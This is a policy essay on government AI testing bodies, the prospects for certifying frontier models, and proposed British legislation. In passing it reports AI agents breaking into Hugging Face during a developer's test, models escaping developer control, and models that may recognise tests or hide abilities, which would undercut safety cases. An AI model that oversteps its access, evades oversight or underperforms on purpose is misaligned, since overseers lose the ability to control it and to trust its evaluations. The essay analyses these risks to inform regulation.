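- report incidents to the government rapidly
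- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and rules change

The first duty addresses the Medicare incident because it would apply while a model was still in development. The rules would also apply to the company rather than to a particular product. If the final law keeps that wording, a company with other business in Australia could not avoid the rules on the grounds that it had never sold the model in question there.

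The announcement included no draft legislation, starting date or threshold for deciding which companies and models the law would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). It also leaves undecided whether models must be evaluated before release, or whether a bad result would block the release. The ministers promised "significant penalties" but gave no figures.

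The institute's role is also slightly unclear. In the joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the ministers said the regulator would work with the institute "to provide technical expertise and oversight". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, citing officials, reported that the institute would carry out the independent assessments itself. In either case, Australia would separate the testers from the officials who impose penalties. Engineers could then be more willing to talk openly to the testers, although they would know that the regulator might eventually see what they said.

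Australia's institute may struggle to test the models. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for people to do the testing. AISI does similar work with many times the institute's budget. Australia could borrow some expertise from Britain, but the May memorandum was not written to support a regulator.

Albanese called Australia "a first mover", which overlooks the EU's powers. The Australian proposal could still be a more useful example for Britain than the EU's rules, because Australia also started with an advisory institute and has a similar system of government. It will test whether a country with a medium-sized market can impose these duties without losing access to models.

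### Smaller institutes and China's registration system

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a government technology agency, and it has had a staff of about 23. South Korea followed that November with an institute at a state research centre and planned to employ at least 30 people there. Canada's institute, founded the same month, works with CIFAR, a research organisation. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. In January 2025, France combined expertise from several state bodies under the name INESIA.

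India announced its institute that same month. It distributes projects among universities and other partners instead of concentrating them in one laboratory, and it emphasizes Indian languages and data. During consultations in 2024, officials had chosen to focus on standards and identifying risks rather than regulation.

These institutes' teams are too small to repeat all of AISI's tests on every frontier model. They can usefully look for problems that a British or American tester would miss, such as a safeguard that blocks a request in English but allows it in Korean.

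In China, before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, it must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can therefore keep a chatbot off the market until they are satisfied, which neither AISI nor the EU AI Office can do.

Much of the assessment concerns content, including political material that the state forbids, and the power to block releases protects people only from the dangers officials test for. A registered chatbot has passed a test of what it says to the public, which is poor evidence of whether the underlying model could attack a network. The rules also do not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally, and some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began with such models.

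### The International Network

Ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made AISI its coordinator. The new name leaves out the word "safety", as do the names of the British and American institutes. The Network has no power over developers or its own members.

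Its most practical work has been joint testing. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024 on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, so none had to negotiate access. In a second exercise, members tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that people needed to check the grading done by AI models. In a third exercise, in July 2025, members examined how to test agents, particularly for leaks of sensitive information and for cyber capabilities.

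The agent exercise was mainly about testing methods, not ranking models. Two institutes can run the same task on the same model and publish very different numbers without either making a mistake. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and both institutes give it ten attempts. If one reports the average success rate, its score will be about 30%. If the other counts the task as solved when any attempt succeeds, it has a 97% chance of recording a success, because the chance of ten failures is only about 3% (0.7¹⁰). Differences in token limits, tools, translations and graders can widen the gap.

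Institutes need to agree on their methods before they compare scores. They can instead compare conclusions reached by different methods, as AISI and CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but if the conclusions differ, they need to know each other's methods in detail to find out why.

In 2026 the Network published key practices and open questions on measuring and evaluating AI, according to NIST. Shared practices would help the smaller institutes most, because they could adopt methods that AISI and CAISI had already tried. Developers could also prepare for one kind of test instead of ten. But the practices are voluntary, and agreeing on how to measure a capability does not commit any government to a view on what level is too high.

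What its members can share also limits the Network. The most capable models are usually closed, and a developer's agreement with one government does not give the others access. Some tests may be too secret to show to every member. Closer partners can do more in pairs, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3.

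## What certifying a frontier model as safe would require

AISI has never certified a model as safe and has said several times that it does not intend to. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) states that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" AISI gave developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy" and described itself as "a secondary check". It explained that advanced AI testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice".

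Nine months later, AISI wrote more bluntly in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

AISI does not appear to have changed this position. In December 2025 the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* described AISI's findings as helping companies to make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decisions with the companies. It also presents AISI's work as "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development", which a hurried reader could mistake for reassurance about the models.

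In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide "appropriate assurance" that AI systems are safe. AISI had not claimed to provide that assurance, so the two institutes disagreed more about what a government tester should offer than about what the tests showed.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate lets people rely on a product they cannot test themselves. The certificate needs seven parts to work, and AISI has some of them.

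| Part | Question it answers | AISI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Defined product | Which version does the certificate cover? | AISI knows which checkpoint it tested, but the developer may release another |
| Standard with a pass mark | How good is good enough? | AISI has tests and scores but no pass mark |
| Competent, independent assessor | Why believe the result? | AISI has the skills and sells no models, but developers control its access |
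| Stated scope of use | Who may use the product, and for what? | AISI describes its test conditions but approves no uses |
| Monitoring after issue | Is the product still good enough? | AISI retests some models but has no duty to follow them all |
| Withdrawal | What happens if it isn't? | AISI cannot order a model off the market |
| Liability | Who answers for a mistake? | AISI gives no warranty and holds developers responsible for their models' safety |

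The most serious gap is the lack of a pass mark. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate mitigations. They named help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. In November 2024, AISI wrote that it was working with others on specific thresholds.

Companies have set their own safety standards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds. These commitments are useful, but companies can change the standards they set for themselves.

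A numerical standard would be clearer but very hard to check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched one under which a model would fail if it had at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that killed 1,000 people or more. By the rule of three, confirming from experience alone that a model met this standard would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. A month later, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from GovAI and AISI, stated its threshold in words instead. It argued that nobody could yet evaluate numerical thresholds reliably, and that attaching test results to one would give a false impression of rigour.

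AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for the tests. A certificate needs a public standard, but AISI could publish the standard and still keep those details confidential, just as driving examiners publish the manoeuvres a learner must perform but not the route.

Independence is a harder problem. AISI's most useful work with developers has been finding weaknesses and helping to fix them. If AISI then certified the repaired product, it would partly be judging its own advice. For this reason, international rules forbid product certifiers from consulting on the products they certify. AISI could put its advisers and certifiers in separate teams, but its staff is small.

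A certifier normally assesses anyone who applies. AISI said in 2024 that it couldn't evaluate every released model, and that it chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, using evidence such as the computing power used in training. If it issued certificates on that basis, a model might lack one because it was dangerous, because AISI had never got to it, or because its developer had declined to share it, as with Mythos 5.1.

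The scope of use is hard to define for a general-purpose product. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with each sector's regulators to run tests for particular settings. A hospital would learn more from a certificate for summarising patients' notes than from one for a chatbot in general. But this approach does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals will not keep to the approved uses.

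Monitoring depends on people reporting what goes wrong. In October 2026 ministers planned amendments to a cyber security bill that would cover serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The same month, American agencies published a definition of a near miss that included events presenting "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an agent breaking its operator's controls, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A certifier would want these reports because a near miss can show, before anyone gets hurt, that a model no longer meets the standard.

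### How aircraft certification works, and how it fails

Aviation certification has all seven parts. Before airlines can fly a new model of aircraft, its manufacturer needs a type certificate from an aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The type certificate covers the design, including the software. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own certificate of airworthiness, and the airline needs permission to operate it.

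An aircraft manufacturer and the aviation authority first agree which rules apply to the design. The manufacturer then shows that the design meets each rule, using calculations, ground tests and test flights. The usual target for any failure that would probably destroy a large airliner is a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour.

No test programme could confirm that directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. If two independent systems each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of both failing in that hour is one in ten billion.

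This calculation works because engineers know what each part does and can keep the parts separate. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. A developer can add two filters, but if both were trained on similar examples, the same disguised request may get past both.

Aviation authorities assess software by examining how the manufacturer specified, wrote, reviewed and tested it. They do not rely on failure rates, because faulty code fails every time the conditions that trigger the fault arise. They demand the most evidence for software that could cause an aircraft to crash. This is the closest precedent in aviation for certifying AI, but it depends heavily on engineers tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, which the people who train a language model cannot do with its weights.

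Once an aircraft is in service, the manufacturer has to report serious defects. The authority can order repairs to every aircraft of that type or ground them all.

The system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified it in 2017 as an amended version of a 1967 design, so Boeing did not have to start from scratch. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development it made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Boeing's own employees, acting on the FAA's behalf, had also done much of the certification work.

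Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and grounded it only after the second crash.

A certifier of frontier models would face stronger versions of the same pressures. Developers also know far more about their products than any outsider does, and they change those products in weeks rather than years. For example, a certificate based on AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards would not have covered the final version, which AISI could not verify.

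Aircraft certification also mostly deals with accidents, whereas AI testers have to think about attackers. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, is a closer match in that respect. A laboratory checks a product against written security requirements. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a fairly high rating in 2002, but the requirements were written for a setting with no hostile users and only casual attacks. A customer who read only the rating could easily have believed that Windows 2000 would withstand a determined hacker.

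### Safety cases

Authorities can write detailed rules for aircraft because engineers broadly agree on what makes one safe. Researchers have no such agreement about frontier models, and many therefore favour safety cases, which need fewer rules.

A safety case has four components, according to Buhl and colleagues: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer usually writes it, and an independent reviewer checks it before someone decides whether to go ahead. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The developer has to explain why passing the tests shows that the model is safe enough, not just list the tests it passed.

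Industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Before then, companies could follow design rules without thinking hard about the dangers of their own systems. A regulator now has to approve a safety case before it licenses a nuclear plant, petrochemical installation or railway. These fields therefore certify complex systems without a complete list of rules.

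Two reviewers may judge the same safety case differently, and a long, confidential document is hard for outsiders to check. Critics also say safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because a good one is hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

AISI has helped develop the safety case method but does not approve anyone's safety case. In August 2024 it set out to become a centre for research on sketches of safety cases, and offered to look for flaws in them informally. The work is still at an early stage. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) called the debate about frontier AI safety cases "nascent" and proposed rethinking its foundations.

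### The argument from inability

The simplest safety case claims that a model cannot do serious harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues worked through this argument for cyber attacks:

1. **State the objective.** Releasing the model will not create an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Divide the risk.** Testers can check familiar kinds of attack. Nobody can list new kinds in advance, so the developer promises to watch for them, to revise the safety case if they appear, and to take the model offline in an emergency.
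3. **Choose the easiest harmful scenarios.** One example is a technically literate person with no hacking skills who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model can't help with this, it probably can't help with anything harder.
4. **Find tasks that stand in for the scenario.** The testers use capture-the-flag challenges and set thresholds from how well people of different skill levels perform.
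5. **Test the model.** It scores below the threshold, and the developer shows that the testers tried hard to bring out its ability and that it was not hiding any.

If every step holds, nobody needs to know how good the safeguards are or how the model would choose to behave, but every step can fail. Security agencies may know of unpublished attack methods, so the testers may choose the wrong scenarios. A tester under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly. A hostile state may have private data that would make the model much better at hacking. Even the promise to take the model offline is doubtful, because the developer would lose money by keeping that promise.

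Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching a probability to each claim and carrying it through the argument. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the five steps, and her doubts about them are independent, she should be only about 59% sure that the whole argument holds (0.9⁵).

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability fails once the model gains that capability. In late 2023 even the best models usually failed AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, so a developer could plausibly have claimed that its model would not raise a beginner to that level. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was completing most of the expert-level tasks. This does not prove that releasing such a model would be dangerous, but its developer can no longer use that argument to claim that release would be safe.

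The developer could raise the threshold and claim only that the model cannot break into a well-defended network. This works for a while, but each higher threshold needs longer and more expensive tests. After the Zero Energy results of December 2026, the developer could claim little more than that the model had not been shown to beat human defenders.

In August 2024, AISI wrote that capability tests were enough for some severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. It said much more capable models might need "different types of arguments and evidence".

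### From inability to safeguards

Once a model can do the harm, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent it. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument. It is harder to make than an inability argument, partly because it doesn't cover theft of the model. A stolen model that can plan a cyber attack is dangerous because the safeguards stay on the developer's computers, whereas one that can't would need further training before a thief could use it for that purpose.

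The safety case must cover how well the developer protects the model's weights. A control argument that relies on filters outside the model does not work for open-weight models. The safety case must also cover the developer's internal use. Checks on customers' requests would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running.

A control argument can also fail suddenly, even if the model has not changed, because a newly published jailbreak may mean that earlier evidence no longer applies.

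The burden of proof also changes as models become more capable. When evaluators look for a dangerous ability in a weak model, the developer can point to their failure to find one. The developer of a capable model has to show that its defences will hold against methods nobody has invented yet. AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so an honest developer cannot claim that its safeguards are unbreakable, but it can claim that breaking them takes more skill, time or money than likely attackers have, and that it would notice an attempt soon enough to stop it. A certifier would then have to decide which attackers to plan for and how much delay is enough.

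The other alternative Goemans and colleagues mention is trustworthiness, meaning that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't. That would require confidence in how it behaves when nobody is testing it, which is hard to establish if it can recognise a test.

### Certifying each model

Despite these problems, certifying a particular model is attractive because customers want to know about the product they use. The certificate could identify the model's version, safeguards and permitted uses, and could expire after a few months or whenever the developer made a significant change.

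The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to set a defensible pass mark for a system with so many possible uses. Supporters of certification can reply that other fields certify under uncertainty. Medicines regulators approve drugs after trials that often involve only a few thousand patients. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of producing no cases of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000. Regulators accept this risk because they keep collecting reports after approval and can withdraw the drug.

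The comparison with medicines shows that certifiers do not need certainty, but it has limits. A bad medicine mainly harms the people who take it, and usually slowly enough for doctors to notice. A model with a serious flaw could help one person harm thousands of strangers. Withdrawing a model also works only if the developer can switch it off, so the comparison fits closed models much better than open-weight ones.

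### Certifying the developer's processes

Another approach is to certify how a company works. ISO 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, and auditors already certify companies against it. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cited it among the standards that inform the company's approach.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from an American advocacy group, goes further by proposing a federal regulator that would set minimum safety standards for frontier developers. The regulator would draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and could never lower a standard it had set.

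This avoids issuing a new certificate for every checkpoint. It could also cover the period before release, when some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened. Aviation's treatment of software is a respectable precedent.

But a company can follow a good process and still produce a dangerous model. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds that existing international standards are often abstract, were not written for frontier AI and change too slowly. Companies' own rules can also become obsolete quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its safety rulebook was outdated and began to rewrite it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An auditor could have correctly certified OpenAI's compliance a month earlier, but customers would have learned little about whether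 the rules were adequate.

### Accrediting private auditors

Governments could also accredit private firms to do the assessments, which means checking that the firms are competent. This would add capacity that AISI lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Each audit would have an AI Assurance Level indicating what readers must assume to trust the audit's conclusions.

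Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that evaluate models for uses such as critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks testing and certification bodies in many industries, could then approve the firms that met those requirements. AISI would remain a technical authority without having to vouch for any model.

The idea has more momentum in the United States. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 and California's register of auditors are attempts to build it into state policy. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for external auditors. That month, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) committed OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements.

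Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent threat, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported, citing Politico. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control, and be grave enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

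Even then, only the Commerce Department could suspend the model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. In June a letter from the department had forced Anthropic to take its best models offline, so the company has a clear interest in this safeguard. The underlying framework would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

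Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill in the House of Representatives. The proposal would require evaluators to report extreme danger, but it would not produce safety certificates. If the evaluators reported nothing, that would mean only that they had not found extreme danger.

The usual worry about private auditors is that the companies they inspect pay them. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator could still be lenient in order to get hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their confidential information. Accreditation can establish that an auditor is competent, but independence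 would probably also require that someone other than the developer choose the auditor and that rules prevent the developer from suppressing the findings.

### Certifying nothing yet

AISI's own practice amounts to a fourth position, that nobody should certify frontier models until the science improves. A hospital or bank could drop its own precautions because of an official seal, and most customers would not read the conditions attached to it. The history of Windows 2000 suggests that even a fully accurate certificate can mislead. If a certified model caused a disaster, people might stop believing the government's other warnings about AI.

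Delaying certification is a problem because companies release models and customers rely on them in the meantime. Developers already mention AISI's testing in their launch documents, and customers may treat this as an informal seal of approval. It is a poor one because it has no pass mark, expiry date or stated scope. Other fields began certifying before their science was complete, and having to write a standard helped some of them work out what to measure.

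A narrower certificate could state that a particular version of a model, with particular safeguards, withstood a set number of hours of expert attack on a given date. It would not use the word "safe". AISI already makes measurements of this kind, but someone would still have to decide how many hours are enough and accept responsibility if that decision turned out to be wrong.

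## Proposals to give British testing legal force

Labour won the general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). By the start of December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill to do this. Two parliamentary committees called for one that autumn, though they were concerned about different dangers.

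### The promise of January 2025

Weeks before the election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the final report of its inquiry into how Britain governs AI, with recommendations addressed to whichever party took office. According to *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee thought it was right to leave AI to the existing regulator in each sector.

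The new government replied in January 2025. It agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models. It also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, as the Society for Computers & Law (SCL) reported in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). An Act of Parliament would establish the institute and define its functions.

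These were separate commitments. The government said the statutory footing would strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so it could have kept that promise without giving AISI any power over them.

It had kept neither promise by December 2025, when MPs debated AI safety. The minister who replied said Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits without making it safe, "nor without agency over its development", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. In April 2026 Narayan told an MP that Britain should regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. That approach puts duties mainly on organisations that use a model, such as banks and hospitals, rather than on the company that trained it. "Vast majority" left room for the exception for frontier models that the manifesto had promised, but Narayan did not offer it.

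### The minister's case for waiting

Narayan gave his fullest defence of the voluntary system on 8 July 2026, in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked him whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over their models.

Narayan answered that the outcome mattered more than the mechanism. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained access to unreleased models through a statute. Britain was the only country outside the US with early access to closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI had won that access through its expertise, so anyone who wanted to replace the system should show that a law would do better. He was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing at some point.

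Narayan's first fact is weaker than it sounds. China requires a security assessment before many chatbots can launch. Few other governments have tried to get early access by law, so the lack of examples shows only that the method is untested. Narayan also called Britain's access "very tenuous". He meant that ministers should be careful not to disturb it, but a legal guarantee might improve a tenuous arrangement.

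Maynard then raised the quality of AISI's access, saying it had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. Both men could be right, since AISI can run a wide range of tests without having time to finish them. Narayan agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop the release of such models, and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either.

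On 3 August he went slightly further, telling Reuters that Britain would "look at" regulation if circumstances changed and it seemed a better way to protect the public (Sandle, *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*). He also said AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. Four weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

By Narayan's own test, that was a reason to reconsider. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and enclosed an article he had published in *The Times* instead. A fortnight later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling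 to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. By autumn 2026 ministers had reopened the decision to legislate, though in January 2025 they had only the details left to settle.

### Four possible legal positions for AISI

The smallest change would be to establish AISI in law without giving it new powers. Ministers created AISI and have since renamed it, narrowed its remit and moved it to another department, all without an Act of Parliament. An Act could make such changes harder, guarantee the director's right to publish, and require AISI to report to Parliament each year.

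The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly proposed making AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. AISI would develop the science of evaluation, promote international standards, and support outside assessments of models and of developers' safety practices. Its independence would ease the worry that a prime minister can choose which of AISI's advice the public sees, but would not help AISI test a model that its developer refused to share.

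A power to demand access would in principle deal with such a refusal, but it would be difficult to draft. A bill would need to define which models it covered, how long before release AISI must receive them, and whether developers must also supply versions with the safeguards off. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out another choice, between testing the model alone and testing an agent with its tools, passwords and network access. The incidents of summer 2026 involved agents, so a law that covered only the model would miss much of the danger. On its own, this power would give AISI more access but would not let it stop a launch.

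ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), proposed in a briefing giving AISI authority to "regulate, oversee, and enforce safety standards" for frontier models. The LabourList article made the same suggestion because AISI already has the technical expertise. ControlAI has also drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban the development of superintelligence and create powers to monitor it. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, a bill of that name has reached Parliament as a private member's bill. Backbenchers and peers introduce these bills without the government's backing, and few become law.

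The fourth option is a new regulator that would rely on AISI's evidence. The Tony Blair Institute also opposed making AISI a regulator, and in November the business committee recommended a separate one.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, first introduced a private member's bill in 2023 that would instead create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor risks to the whole system. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. That is strong support for the principle, but it does not show which of these designs people would choose.

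### Whether the same body should test and punish

The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies may be less candid with a body that can punish them. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells a tester that one of the company's filters misses requests disguised in a certain way. At present, the tester would use this information to attack the filter and help repair it. If the tester's employer could fine OpenAI, the remark might become evidence against the company, and its lawyers would want to approve such remarks first.

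British aviation separates investigation from regulation, partly so that pilots and engineers can describe their mistakes to someone who has no power to take away their licences. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why a crash happened and does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines.

Separation would also keep AISI from judging repairs that it had helped to design.

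Medicine is a partial counterexample. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, compared AI with pharmaceuticals and said no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Britain's medicines regulator assesses the evidence for a drug, licenses it and can withdraw it. Companies must supply evidence to get a licence, so the regulator depends less on their goodwill. But drug companies have sometimes held back unfavourable trial results, and supporters of separation expect AI developers to do the same.

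The argument against separation is that few people can do AISI's work, and a new regulator would have to compete for them with AISI and with companies that pay far more. If it hired few specialists, it would depend on AISI to explain its own evidence. Existing regulators have this problem on a smaller scale. The chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the human rights committee that resources were the greatest hurdle in regulating AI, and that her budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012.

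Two bodies would also take longer to act than one. A developer may give AISI only a week or two before a launch, and in that time AISI would have to finish testing, write up its results and persuade a second organisation. Setting up the regulator would take longer still. The government published its plans for the Online Safety Act in April 2019, Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, and the first major duties took effect in March 2025, even though the Act gave its powers to an existing regulator, Ofcom.

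Separating AISI from the regulator might not protect candour very well either. If AISI passes its findings to the regulator, developers will assume that anything they tell AISI will reach the regulator too. Parliament could limit this by making the regulator collect its own formal evidence and letting AISI pass on volunteered information only when it revealed an immediate danger. The regulator would then sometimes repeat AISI's work, and might approve a model without knowing about a weakness that AISI had found.

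Separation still seems the better choice for Britain. A combined body would be quicker, but it could lose the information that developers volunteer, which makes AISI's tests better than most outsiders'.

### The ten gaps in "Guardrails for growth"

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the successor to the committee that questioned Narayan in July, published its report on 18 November 2026. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee argued that safety is good for growth because businesses are more likely to use AI if they trust it. It calculated from Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development productivity estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It also thought Britain could export its testing expertise.

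Former employees of AI companies had also told the committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties discouraged staff from raising concerns, according to SCL. Former employees who testify may be unusually critical of the companies they left, but contracts that discourage complaints make it harder to check their claims.

The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's protections:

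| Gap | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds | Companies set their own |
| Statutory powers to access models | AISI needs the developer's consent |
| Independent verification of safety claims | AISI tests many models but verifies none as safe |
| Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | AISI's recommended practices are voluntary |
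| Mandatory, independently scrutinised assessments before high-risk systems launch | None for frontier models |
| Mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | Ministers plan to cover serious cases in a cyber security bill |
| Powers to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | None for frontier models |
| Safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed | AISI can test them, but nobody can recall them |
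| Liability and routes to redress | General law, mostly written before modern AI |
| Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law, while many developers' staff work abroad |

A power to demand access would close the second gap and help with the third and fifth. It would not address the seventh, so the committee wanted measures beyond better testing.

Under its proposals, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply technical evidence for those decisions, and the new regulator would enforce them. The regulator could order independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a launch, and suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control.

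Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger another assessment. Reassessment would help with cases like GPT-5.5, whose final safeguards AISI could not verify. It could also create a great deal of work, depending on what counted as "material", because developers change their products constantly.

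Letting ministers set the thresholds has a drawback, because they also want the companies that must meet them to invest in Britain. The committee's answer was that companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets each threshold, on what evidence, and how to challenge it. That would improve on the present arrangement, in which each company decides for itself what is safe enough.

Some developers now support legislation in principle. Amodei published a second essay in November proposing principles for AI laws, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Anthropic has lobbied mainly on American law, however, and a developer can support audits without accepting that a British regulator may halt its training runs.

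Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, which gives ministers until mid-January 2027. In its announcement of 30 November, less than a fortnight after the committee reported, Downing Street did not mention an AI bill but promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That bill mainly concerns organisations that attackers target, although the planned amendments on AI incidents would extend it somewhat.

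### The human rights committee's broader bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, drawing on ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The committee was more concerned with discrimination, privacy, and people's ability to challenge decisions influenced by AI than with cyber attacks and weapons. Its examples included facial recognition in public places and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause.

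The committee, too, found that the law places most duties on the organisations that use AI and too few on the companies that build it. It wrote in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that no British regulator can test a system before release or block it, and that AISI has no statutory power.

The committee wanted a single independent regulator to cover AI in every sector, with power to set codes of practice and impose sanctions. High-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). Parliament would ban some uses after a public consultation. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the proposed bans also covered developing very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence.

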